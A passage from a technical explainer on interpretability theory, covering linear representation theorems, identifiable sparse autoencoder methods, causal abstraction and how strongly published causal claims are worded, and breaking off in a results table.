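If each label's vector points the same way as its images but has length 10, both classifiers give the correct label a probability of 99.99%. Their predictions differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.01% among the wrong labels. But no linear map turns one representation into the other, since cats and cars are opposite each other in the first and not in the second. A linear probe can separate animals from vehicles only in the first classifier, where the sum of the two coordinates is positive for animals and negative for vehicles. In the second, the midpoint between cats and dogs is also the midpoint between cars and trucks, so no straight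 line separates the two groups.

Lengthening the label vectors brings the predictions as close together as we like without changing these arrangements. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Nielsen and colleagues found that some trained classifiers performed similarly but had substantially different representations, apparently for a similar reason. They also define a measure of closeness based on the variation in log-probabilities, and prove that models close by this measure have similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations.

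Next words are much less predictable than the labels of photographs, so a language model has to get more of its probabilities right. But the theorem uses logarithms of probabilities, which can differ greatly for rare words with little effect on the training loss. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how closely trained language models satisfy the theorem.

### Which variables, and in which layer?

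The theorems also apply only to the vector just before the output, whereas analysts often study intermediate layers. Liu and colleagues note that linear representations often appear in those layers and can weaken or change before the last one. The theorems don't explain these earlier representations, because a later layer could use a nonlinear function of what an earlier layer represents.

Liu and colleagues call the variables that generate text, c, "human-interpretable concepts", but their proof doesn't require the variables to be interpretable. It assumes that the context affects the next word only through c. The word after "San" is often "Francisco", so c must record that the last word was "San". To satisfy the assumption for all text, c would have to include a huge amount of such detail, most of which would not resemble the concepts people use to describe text.

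The theorem also doesn't favour the familiar way of dividing c into concepts. Suppose c consists of a topic, sports or politics, and a sentiment, positive or negative. We can replace topic with a new variable that is 1 for positive sports texts and negative political texts, and 0 otherwise. Together with sentiment, it distinguishes the same four combinations as topic and sentiment. The list of log-probabilities is identical, so the theorem supports the new variable just as well as topic.

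The length of the list is another obstacle. Twenty binary concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, while the representation in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, for example, has 4,096 entries. The matrix A compresses more than a million numbers into 4,096, so many different lists give the same representation, and inverting A is not enough to recover the list. If the concepts were independent given the context, the list would have a simpler structure because each log-probability would be a sum of twenty terms. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) restates the result with separate entries for each concept, but recovering them remains an ill-posed problem.

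### Weekdays on a circle

The weekday circle, the first section's counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, can also represent times between two days. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) tested this in the language model Mistral 7B. The phrase "very late on Monday" moved the representation around the circle towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" moved it towards Sunday. No single direction captures this order, because moving steadily along a line never leads from Sunday back to Monday.

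The circle is consistent with the theorem of Liu and colleagues, which allows concepts with more than two values. A weekday has seven log-probabilities, and A could map them to seven points on a circle. But the theorem does not imply that neighbouring days will be next to each other. It also does not determine whether a point between Monday and Tuesday represents a time between them or uncertainty about the day.

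*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines whether the context instead shifts the representations of all seven days, so that some points fall between days without representing an intermediate time. To separate these explanations, the study took 49,678 excerpts of ordinary text that ended in the name of a day, replaced that name with each of the seven days in turn, and recorded the activations. If the context moves all seven points together, a position between two days in the original plot is weak evidence that the model represents a continuous circle of time.

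### Do different models converge?

If prediction pushes all models towards the same representation, different models should become more alike as they improve. Huh and colleagues proposed this convergence in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. It goes further than the theorems above because it includes models that are trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, and so do not make the same predictions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

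The evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. One kind of measure counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours two models share. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected both kinds for the similarity expected by chance, which can be higher for larger models and when researchers search many layers for the best match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the results as showing that the growth in CKA with model size largely disappeared, while the growth in shared neighbours remained. Larger models were therefore more alike in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in the distances between those inputs.

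Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the highest score across layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. They conclude that convergence in overall structure remains an open question.

Similarity does not always come from learning, either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that trained models were less alike than models with random weights, as measured by CKA (an average of 0.612 compared with 0.864). The similarity between trained models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. The study attributes this similarity partly to shared architecture and partly to the statistics of language.

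None of these measures directly tests the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, because a linear map can change distances and neighbours. Suppose three inputs have the representations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second input is nearest to the first, but if we stretch the first coordinate tenfold, the third becomes nearest. Two models with identical predictions could therefore have different nearest neighbours for the same input, so a measure unaffected by linear maps, like the one used on GPT-2, is a better test of the theorem.

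Even perfect agreement between models would not show that they had learned human concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement may reflect spurious correlations and does not establish what a representation is about. For example, two models trained on photographs in which nearly every sheep stands on grass may learn the same representation, one that mixes sheep with grass.

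## Can concepts be extracted from a finished model with a guarantee?

Even if training a language model to predict text makes its activations linearly related to the concepts behind the text, an analyst still has to undo an unknown linear map to recover those concepts. Ordinary sparse autoencoders are used for this without a guarantee, and many of their features change when someone retrains them with a new random seed. Several newer methods add assumptions under which the solution is provably unique. Under those assumptions, some methods are guaranteed to recover the true concepts, while others are guaranteed only to produce the same features in two training runs.

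### Learning from differences between texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of texts. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase involves five concepts, but only the descriptive adjective, the colour and the texture differ. The method does not require knowing which concepts changed.

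Suppose the activation is a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac, where the list c may be much longer than z. Subtracting one activation from the other gives

z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c),

and every concept that the two texts share drops out. This eases the problem of having more concepts than dimensions, because only the concepts that change in some pair need linearly independent directions.

A sparse shift autoencoder has a linear encoder r, which turns each difference d = z̃ − z into a list of estimated concept changes, and a linear decoder q, which rebuilds d from that list (both may add a constant). Training minimises the average of ‖d − q(r(d))‖² while keeping the average number of non-zero entries in r(d) at or below a limit β. Joshi and colleagues prove that without this limit, the estimated changes are correct up to an invertible linear map, so each entry may mix several concepts. If β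 equals the true average number of changes, each entry matches a single concept, up to order and scale. Each column of the decoder is then a steering vector for one concept, which the theorem of Rajendran and colleagues does not provide.

The proof works because mixing concepts adds non-zero entries. An entry that equals sentiment plus topic is non-zero whenever either of them changes, so a mixed solution exceeds the limit. This requires each concept to stay fixed in some of the pairs, and every other concept to change in at least one of those pairs. The two texts in a pair can still be very different. With ten concepts, nine could change in every pair, as long as each concept is sometimes the one that stays fixed.

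### When sentiment and topic always change together

Let s be the change in sentiment and t the change in topic, measured as how much more one text is about sport than the other. Suppose the difference in activations is simply (s, t). The correct entries are s and t, and a mixed solution has the entries s + t and s − t. If the sizes of the changes vary continuously, these are the average numbers of non-zero entries:

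| Pairs in the data | Correct entries | Mixed entries |
|---|---|---|
| Both concepts always change | 2 | 2 |
| Half change only sentiment, half only topic | 1 | 2 |
| A third change only sentiment, a third only topic, a third both | 1.33 | 2 |

In the first row, both solutions meet the limit of 2 and reconstruct every difference perfectly, so the method could return the mixed solution instead of the correct one. The mixed solution's steering vectors are (½, ½) and (½, −½), and each changes both topic and sentiment.

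Adding pairs in which only sentiment changes does not solve the problem. Suppose they make up half the data, and both concepts change in the other half. The correct entries have an average of 1.5 non-zero values per pair, but so do the entries s + t and t. With those entries, the steering vector for t is (−1, 1), which makes a text more about sport and more negative. The researcher needs pairs in which the topic changes and the sentiment does not.

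The theorem also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously, which is a strong assumption for concepts that are either present or absent. Suppose sentiment and topic can each change only by +1 or −1, and that both change in 80% of the pairs and only one changes in the rest. The correct entries, s and t, average 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 non-zero values per pair. The mixed entries, s + t and s − t, average only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, because one of them is zero whenever both concepts change. The mixed solution therefore meets the limit more easily than the correct one.

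Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. In training, they limited the sum of the entries' sizes instead of the number of nonzero entries, because a count has no useful gradient. The proof does not cover this substitute. The scores below are MCCs, computed against the concept labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary SAE | Supervised linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
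| Single words, only the language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Single words, two correlated concepts, one change per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Short biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The method's advantage over ordinary SAEs was largest on the correlated words, where the pairs satisfied the main condition by design. It was much smaller on the four realistic datasets, and a probe trained with labels did better than the method on all four. The method's score on the biographies also varied by ±0.21. More encouragingly, a steering vector for switching from English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. Ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines on this test.

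These experiments used pairs of texts that earlier researchers had designed to contrast. Joshi and colleagues say that in practice the pairs could be any two random texts from a dataset. But then almost every concept in the dataset would change in some pair, and the number of changing concepts could easily exceed the number of dimensions, which the theorem does not allow.

### Unmixing log-probabilities

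Concept Component Analysis (ConCA), a method by Liu and colleagues, needs only single texts. It builds on the version of their next-word theorem that has separate entries for each concept, so twenty binary concepts need only 40 entries. Each entry is a log-posterior, the logarithm of the probability that a concept has a certain value, given the text. The shorter list requires assuming that the text read so far almost completely determines every concept. In the earlier theorem, the next word could also help determine the concepts.

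ConCA is meant to undo the linear mixture that turns these log-posteriors into the representation. A linear encoder followed by a normalisation step estimates the log-posteriors, and a linear decoder rebuilds the representation from them. Many sets of log-posteriors fit, so the training loss adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error to select among them.

An ordinary SAE penalises entries that differ from zero, because zero means that a feature is absent. Log-posteriors work the other way round. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so an entry of zero means that the concept is certainly present. Take a text that is clearly about sport:

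| Concept | Probability | Log-posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Law | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Cooking | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Medicine | 0.01 | −4.61 |

The absolute values of the log-posteriors add up to 13.8, nearly all of it from the three absent concepts. If all four concepts had a probability of 0.99, the sum would be only 0.04. Penalising this sum would therefore favour explanations in which every concept is present. The probabilities themselves add up to 1.02 in the first case and 3.96 in the second, so Liu and colleagues convert the entries back to probabilities before applying the penalty. Because the exponential function can make training unstable, they use smooth substitutes for it.

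Sparsity fits the theorem less neatly than this example suggests. The theorem has an entry for every value of a concept, including "not about sport". Exactly one value of each concept is true, so with twenty binary concepts, the 40 probabilities always add up to 20, and about 20 of them are close to 1 in every text. The assumption that few entries are active makes sense only if the method learns entries for a concept's presence but not its absence, or if most concepts have many possible values.

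The theorem also does not prove that ConCA can undo the mixture it describes. Liu and colleagues rely on older results about sparse dictionaries for that, and they acknowledge that the conditions for those results often aren't met because data is limited and optimisation is difficult.

They compared ConCA with three kinds of SAE on three sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and on small Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. As in their earlier tests of SAEs, they measured how well the best feature for each of 27 concepts correlated with a linear probe. The best version of ConCA averaged correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the SAEs.

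The comparison favours ConCA, though, because its features are linear functions of the representation, apart from the normalisation, as is the probe's estimate. An SAE sets most of its features to zero for any given text, so a feature may represent a concept well and still correlate less with a linear estimate. The sparsity penalty may not explain ConCA's advantage either. In tests on the smallest Pythia model, varying the penalty's strength 2,000-fold hardly changed the correlation.

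Liu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the extracted features for 113 tasks, with 4 to 128 examples each. ConCA often scored higher than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. ConCA also did better in nearly all cases on eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for instance because they had been translated or had random letters added.

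### One dictionary, two codes

The methods above search for the right concept vectors. An SAE's encoder must also determine which features are active in each text and how strongly. This list of strengths is the text's code. Nelson and colleagues proved that two encoders can produce different codes from the same dictionary.

For example, one dictionary could contain both pairs of vectors from the earlier baseball and past-tense example: (1, 0) and (0, 1), then (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). If two features can be active at a time, with strengths of either sign, the activation (2, 2) can be coded exactly as either (2, 2, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1.58, 1.58). An encoder that always uses the first pair and one that always uses the second are both perfectly accurate, but they never turn on the same feature.

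The theorem holds for two or more active features, but it shows only that some dictionaries have this flaw, not that trained ones do.

To exclude it, Nelson and colleagues adapt a condition from signal processing called the restricted isometry property. It requires a dictionary D to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code z:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖², with δ below 1.

The example fails this test. The difference between the two codes for (2, 2) is (2, 2, −1.58, −1.58), which has a squared length of 13, but the dictionary maps it to the zero vector. If the dictionary never maps the difference between two distinct codes to zero, no activation can have two exact codes.

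A dictionary of 4,096 features with 40 active at a time has too many combinations to check, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for features that are active in some pair of actual inputs. If two SAEs satisfy it, reconstruct almost every input to within a small error, and use their features in sufficiently varied combinations, then their dictionaries and codes approximately agree, up to the order and sign of the features. Any disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem does not establish whether the features are the true concepts.

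After a conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues translated the main argument of its proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

They then tested three changes to a TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. The first allows negative strengths, so one vector can represent both a direction and its opposite. The second adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the length-preserving condition. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code in five steps. To compare the codes of two runs, they matched the features and divided the number active in both runs by the number active in at least one. If each run has 40 active features, a score of 0.6 means that 30 of the 50 features active in at least one run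 are active in both.

| Design | Codes, artificial data | Codes, Pythia-160M | Codes, DINOv2 (a vision model) | Dictionary, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.813 |
| With negative strengths | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.873 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.858 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.797 |

The last column is the average cosine similarity between matched dictionary vectors. On artificial data with randomly chosen vectors, the full design was almost perfectly consistent. On Pythia, negative strengths alone worked best, and the two changes most closely connected to the theory made the codes less consistent. The five-step encoder reconstructed the activations of both real models most accurately but gave the least consistent codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the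 best solution.

### Solving for each activation separately

Choi and colleagues use no encoder. They first showed how much accuracy an encoder can lose. On artificial data with 3,072 true vectors, an ordinary SAE learned almost the right dictionary, but the strengths it computed had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. When they kept the dictionary and solved for the best strengths for each activation separately, the correlation rose to 0.98. With 12,288 true vectors, where the SAE had failed to learn the dictionary, the same step raised the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.17. Better strengths therefore have to be found during training, while they can still improve the dictionary.

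Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), therefore alternates between the two tasks. With the dictionary D fixed, it finds for each activation x the non-negative strengths a that minimise

½‖x − Da‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths).

The penalty makes the strengths too small. If x is exactly 3 times one dictionary vector and λ is 0.5, the best strength under the penalty is 2.5. ConSDL therefore keeps the selected features but recalculates their strengths without the penalty, which gives 3 in this example. It then updates the dictionary, with another penalty on features that are active together and have very similar vectors.

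ConSDL recovered the true vectors and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including those where SAEs failed. On four small vision and language models, dictionaries from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their strengths had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures were 1.9% and 13.3% higher than those of the best existing design on each measure.

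A high consistency score can be misleading. Without the penalty on similar vectors, ConSDL's dictionaries for Pythia-160M agreed with each other slightly more (0.84 against 0.81), but 3,191 of the 12,288 features were duplicates. Even a consistent method may find different concepts when the dictionary size changes. In a small dictionary for the image model CLIP, ConSDL learned one feature for golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as large, six features matched it, for properties such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies.

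Choi and colleagues don't prove a new theorem for ConSDL. They cite earlier proofs that this kind of alternation can recover the true dictionary, but those proofs require it to start close to that dictionary. Training ConSDL also takes more compute than training an SAE, and nobody has shown that the method works on models with billions of parameters.

### Preferring the simplest causal graph

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) study image generators that start from noise and remove it step by step. They assume that images have a hierarchy of concepts in which the whole depends on its parts. For example, a bicycle is a particular arrangement of wheels, a frame and handlebars, so their causal graph has arrows from these parts to "bicycle". They rely on causal minimality, the principle that the simplest causal model consistent with the data is the true one. Here, the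 simplest model is the one with the fewest arrows.

Overlaps between the wholes let us separate the parts. Suppose cars depend on wheels and doors, and bicycles depend on wheels and handlebars. Variation in cars identifies wheels and doors only as a group, and variation in bicycles does the same for wheels and handlebars. Wheels are the only part in both groups, so they can be separated from the rest. The theorem requires that, for every part, some set of wholes has only that part in common. In an example from Kong and colleagues, if knights and horses always appear together, the model learns them as one concept, just as sentiment and topic merged in the text example.

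If the concepts also vary enough and the image contains all the information about them, the theorem guarantees that each concept can be recovered up to an invertible function of itself. The theorem requires that the fitted model have no more arrows into each concept than the true graph has. Nobody knows that number for a real image generator, so the researchers tried several levels of sparsity. Graphs with too little sparsity were too dense to interpret, while those with too much no longer explained how the model produced the image.

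Kong and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at three noise levels and linked their features with a standard causal discovery algorithm. One feature from the noisiest stage covered a cat's whole face, while features from the least noisy stage covered only the eyes or the mouth. Suppressing features for nudity reduced the share of images that a nudity detector flagged from 98.7% to 0.7% on one set of adversarial prompts, with little loss of image quality. Their method achieved the best result on two of the four nudity benchmarks.

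These experiments show that the features are useful for controlling the model, but not that they are the true latent variables, since a direction could suppress nudity and still mix several concepts.

### Which assumptions can anyone check?

The methods differ in how much of their theory an analyst can test on real activations:

| Method | What the theory promises | What an analyst can measure | What depends on unknown concepts |
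|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse shift autoencoder | The true changes, up to order and scale | How many dimensions the differences span | Linear encoding, and pairs that change the concepts in varied combinations |
| ConCA | Representations approximately mix log-posteriors | Whether the word vectors point in enough independent directions | The text almost determines every concept, and the words used in the proof suggest similar concepts |
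| Identifiable SAE | Two runs approximately agree | Reconstruction error, the geometry of the dictionary, and how features combine | Nothing, since it does not promise the true concepts |
| ConSDL | No new theorem | Reconstruction error and agreement between runs | Activations are sparse sums of concept vectors |
| Causal minimality | Each concept, up to an invertible function of itself | How sparse the learned graph is | The true graph is sparse, and its parts overlap in the right way |

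The conditions for the identifiable SAE are the easiest to test because they concern the trained SAE and its data, but Nelson and colleagues report a weaker measurement than the theorem requires. They take the features in a code, plus an equal number of close competitors, and compute the matrix of dot products between their vectors. The lengths of codes are exactly preserved if all the eigenvalues of this matrix are 1, so they report the eigenvalues' average squared distance from 1. This average was 0.18 for the TopK SAE on Pythia and 0.11 with the penalty, compared with 1.18 for the four-vector dictionary above.

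The average can be low even if an eigenvalue is 0, which means that some combination of features cancels out completely. This cancellation allowed two codes in the example. Among 80 eigenvalues, a single 0 adds only 0.0125 to the average. The theorem also requires a small reconstruction error for almost every input, but the SAE with the penalty failed to reconstruct about 18% of the squared length of Pythia's activations on average.

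When a method is guaranteed to find true concepts under certain assumptions, an analyst can test the result more easily than the assumptions. For example, she could write pairs of reviews that differ only in sentiment and check that a single entry of the sparse shift autoencoder responds. Joshi and colleagues ran a similar test with held-out pairs that differed in one concept. This test works only for concepts that someone has already labelled, and for those the supervised probe usually scored higher. A guarantee would be most useful for concepts that nobody has labelled. For these, the analyst can compare training runs, but two runs may agree on the same mixture of sentiment and topic.

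## How can we tell whether a model uses a concept found inside it?

An analyst may recover a concept correctly from a model's activations even though the model makes no use of it. Take refusal as an example. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and users sometimes get around this training with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. An analyst might make any of these claims about an activation h:

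| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| h predicts whether the model refuses | Recorded activations and answers |
| Changing h changes how often the model refuses | Experiments that change h on many prompts |
| For this jailbreak, a certain change to h would have caused a refusal | Knowing what the model would have done with this prompt, all else being equal |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls these levels association, intervention and counterfactuals. He arranges them as rungs of a ladder because evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should state which rung a claim belongs to and supply evidence from that rung.

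Association can mislead when two things share a cause. Suppose an early layer detects that a request mentions weapons, and this affects both h and a separate component that triggers refusal. A probe on h then predicts refusals well, but changing h has no effect on them.

The average effect of an intervention across many prompts may not show what it did to a particular prompt, such as a jailbreak. Suppose a steering vector raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 out of 100 prompts. It may have turned 20 compliant answers into refusals, or it may have turned 40 compliant answers into refusals and 20 refusals into compliant answers.

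An analyst can change a neural network's activations and rerun the same prompt, which is impossible with a patient in a medical trial. This makes a counterfactual about an exact change to the activations easy to check. A counterfactual about a concept, such as "the model would have refused if it had represented this request as harmful", is much harder to check, because the analyst has to know which activations represent harmfulness and which others to hold fixed. Even then, as Joshi and colleagues point out, the answer for one prompt does not extend to others without a model of how the network's parts work together.

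A successful intervention also doesn't show that a component is necessary. In activation patching, an analyst copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose two components can each trigger refusal. Copying either one's activation from a refused prompt makes the model refuse, so an analyst who tests only one might call it "the refusal mechanism". But switching it off would not stop the refusals, because the other component still works. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both whether activating a component causes the behaviour and whether switching it off stops the behaviour.

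### How strong are the claims in published papers?

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers' wording goes beyond their methods. They assigned a rung to each claim's wording and a rung to the method behind it. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than the method, 41.1% by one rung and 12.4% by two. In a typical mismatch, a paper reported a patching experiment in words that could imply a unique or necessary mechanism.

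Language models did most of the labelling. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main labels, then seven models independently labelled all the claims. The seven models' agreement on the size of the gap was moderate, at 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labelling rules also treated "may encode" as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional phrases, the share fell to 47.0%.

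The result depends even more on what "encodes" means. Many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can decode the concept, and their evidence supports that claim. Joshi and colleagues present the pilot as a measure of how readers could misunderstand the claims, not as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, found that none of the ten papers they audited had a section listing the assumptions behind its causal claims. They report the same result for a further audit of 30 papers, but this adds little evidence, because the two people who coded those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

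### Swapping a variable between two runs

Causal abstraction is a more demanding test. The analyst writes down a simple algorithm for a task and proposes which parts of the network correspond to its variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing those parts always has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables.

Here is a simplified version of an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A network receives the colours of four objects, x₁ to x₄, with 1 for red and 0 for blue. It should answer "yes" if both pairs of objects match in colour or if neither does. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables:

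B₁ = whether x₁ matches x₂, and B₂ = whether x₃ matches x₄.

It answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The network instead computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. It then computes y = |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄| and answers "yes" if y = 0. The analyst's hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together represent B₁.

To test this, the analyst performs an interchange intervention, which runs the network on a base input but gives some of its parts the values they have for a source input:

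| | Colours | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Red, red, blue, blue | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes |
| Source | Blue, red, blue, blue | 0, 1, 0, 0 | No |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | – | 0, 1, 0, 0 | No |
| Base with only h₁ from the source | – | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes |

In the algorithm, the same swap changes B₁ from true to false and leaves B₂ true, so the answer should become "no". The network outputs "no" when the analyst copies both h₁ and h₂, but not when she copies h₁ alone.

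Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the algorithm's answer. Over all 256 combinations of base and source, it is 100% for h₁ and h₂ together and 66% for h₁ alone. The 66% is above the 50% expected by chance because h₁ contains some information about B₁. Whenever h₁ is 1, the first pair does not match.

In a large network, a variable may be spread over many neurons. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the usual solution, distributed alignment search. The analyst rotates the activations, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's.

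The same comparison can also help developers build inherently interpretable models. A developer decides in advance that h₁ and h₂ will represent B₁, then performs swaps during training and adjusts the network's weights whenever its answer differs from the algorithm's. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2022) proposed this kind of training. The labels in a concept bottleneck control only the value of each concept score, whereas swaps also control how the concept affects the answer. But this training requires an algorithm for the task, and nobody has one for writing arbitrary text.

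Causal abstraction also gives a practical meaning to the equivalence classes in identifiability theorems. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve an abstraction. In the example, an analyst could replace h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference, and swapping the two new numbers together would have exactly the same effect. Blockwise recovery is therefore enough for this test. Mixing h₁ with h₃ would cause a problem, because copying the mixture would also copy information about the second pair.

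### Alignment maps that are too flexible

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map between activations and variables to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, almost any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible answer, every layer has an activation that produces it. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can itself carry out the algorithm that the analyst attributes to the network, by recovering the inputs from the activations, computing the algorithm's answer after a swap, and outputting an activation that produces this answer.

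Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps. A nonlinear map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random weights, using a version of the matching task above with vectors in place of colours. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The task is to name the recipient. The two smallest models never learned to do this, and models with random weights cannot do it. Yet nonlinear maps perfectly aligned untrained models of every size with an algorithm for the task.

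The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect before training began and throughout it, while the accuracy of a linear map (a rotation) rose roughly in step with the model's own. We would expect this if a rotation is too simple to work out the structure of a sentence by itself, so that its success depends more on what the network has learned than a nonlinear map's does.

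Linearity is therefore a stronger restriction here than in the theorem of Rajendran and colleagues, because it rules out most of the maps that would fit. But it may also cause the analyst to miss a concept that the network uses but represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this tradeoff the nonlinear representation dilemma. They find the results for linear maps suggestive, but say they cannot give a formal reason to prefer such maps. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

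Another way to restrict the maps is to require them to work on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with other names. The problem had not shown up on an ordinary test set, which used the same names in new sentences. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that it is best to explore which maps to allow in connection with generalisation and prediction.

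### Linear maps can also mislead

Restricting the map to linear functions does not completely remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two directions that are unrelated in the model's computation.

Suppose an activation has two entries, g and n. The entry g is −1 after "the man" and 1 after "the woman", but the model ignores it when it chooses a verb. The model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive, and n is −0.5 in both cases because both subjects are singular. Now an analyst swaps the position along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence:

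(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5).

The model switches from "is" to "are", as if the subject's gender controlled whether the verb is plural. This happens because the swap turned the difference in g into a change in n.

This result is implausible because the model normally writes "is" after both subjects. The paper's other main example is harder to dismiss. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a plausible hypothesis is that it represents whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If an analyst copies the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first, the hypothesis predicts that the model will answer 81.

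A rotation could not reliably produce this change, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. Of the two dimensions this map used, one separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while the other, perpendicular to it, raised or lowered the answer by 10. When the researchers removed both dimensions from the activations, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time. This is strong evidence that the map had not found the model's usual method of carrying, although it does not prove that the model never uses these dimensions, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

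*Parasite Features* also proves that suitable linear maps exist whenever the two directions separate the relevant cases clearly enough, and gives a stricter condition for rotations. An analyst who finds a good alignment should therefore also remove the proposed variable and check whether the model's ordinary performance drops. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) similarly treat a match with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a model implements it.

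### Can features that look separate be changed separately?

If a model represents sentiment and tense separately, one might expect to change a text's sentiment without changing its tense. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated about 380,000 sentences labelled with four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and subject area (news, science, fantasy or other). They could control how often certain values occurred together, such as positive sentiment and science.

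They first measured how well the features of several kinds of SAE matched the concepts. Most features were informative about only one concept, but each concept was usually spread over many features, and predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten of them. By these measures, the concepts looked well separated, and steering one feature should have had little effect on the others.

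To test this, Mueller and colleagues chose the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. The selectivity score divides the effect on the intended value by the total effect on the values of the other concepts. These are the averages when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the data used to train the autoencoders:

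| Features from | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK SAE | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | 0.29 | 0.37 |

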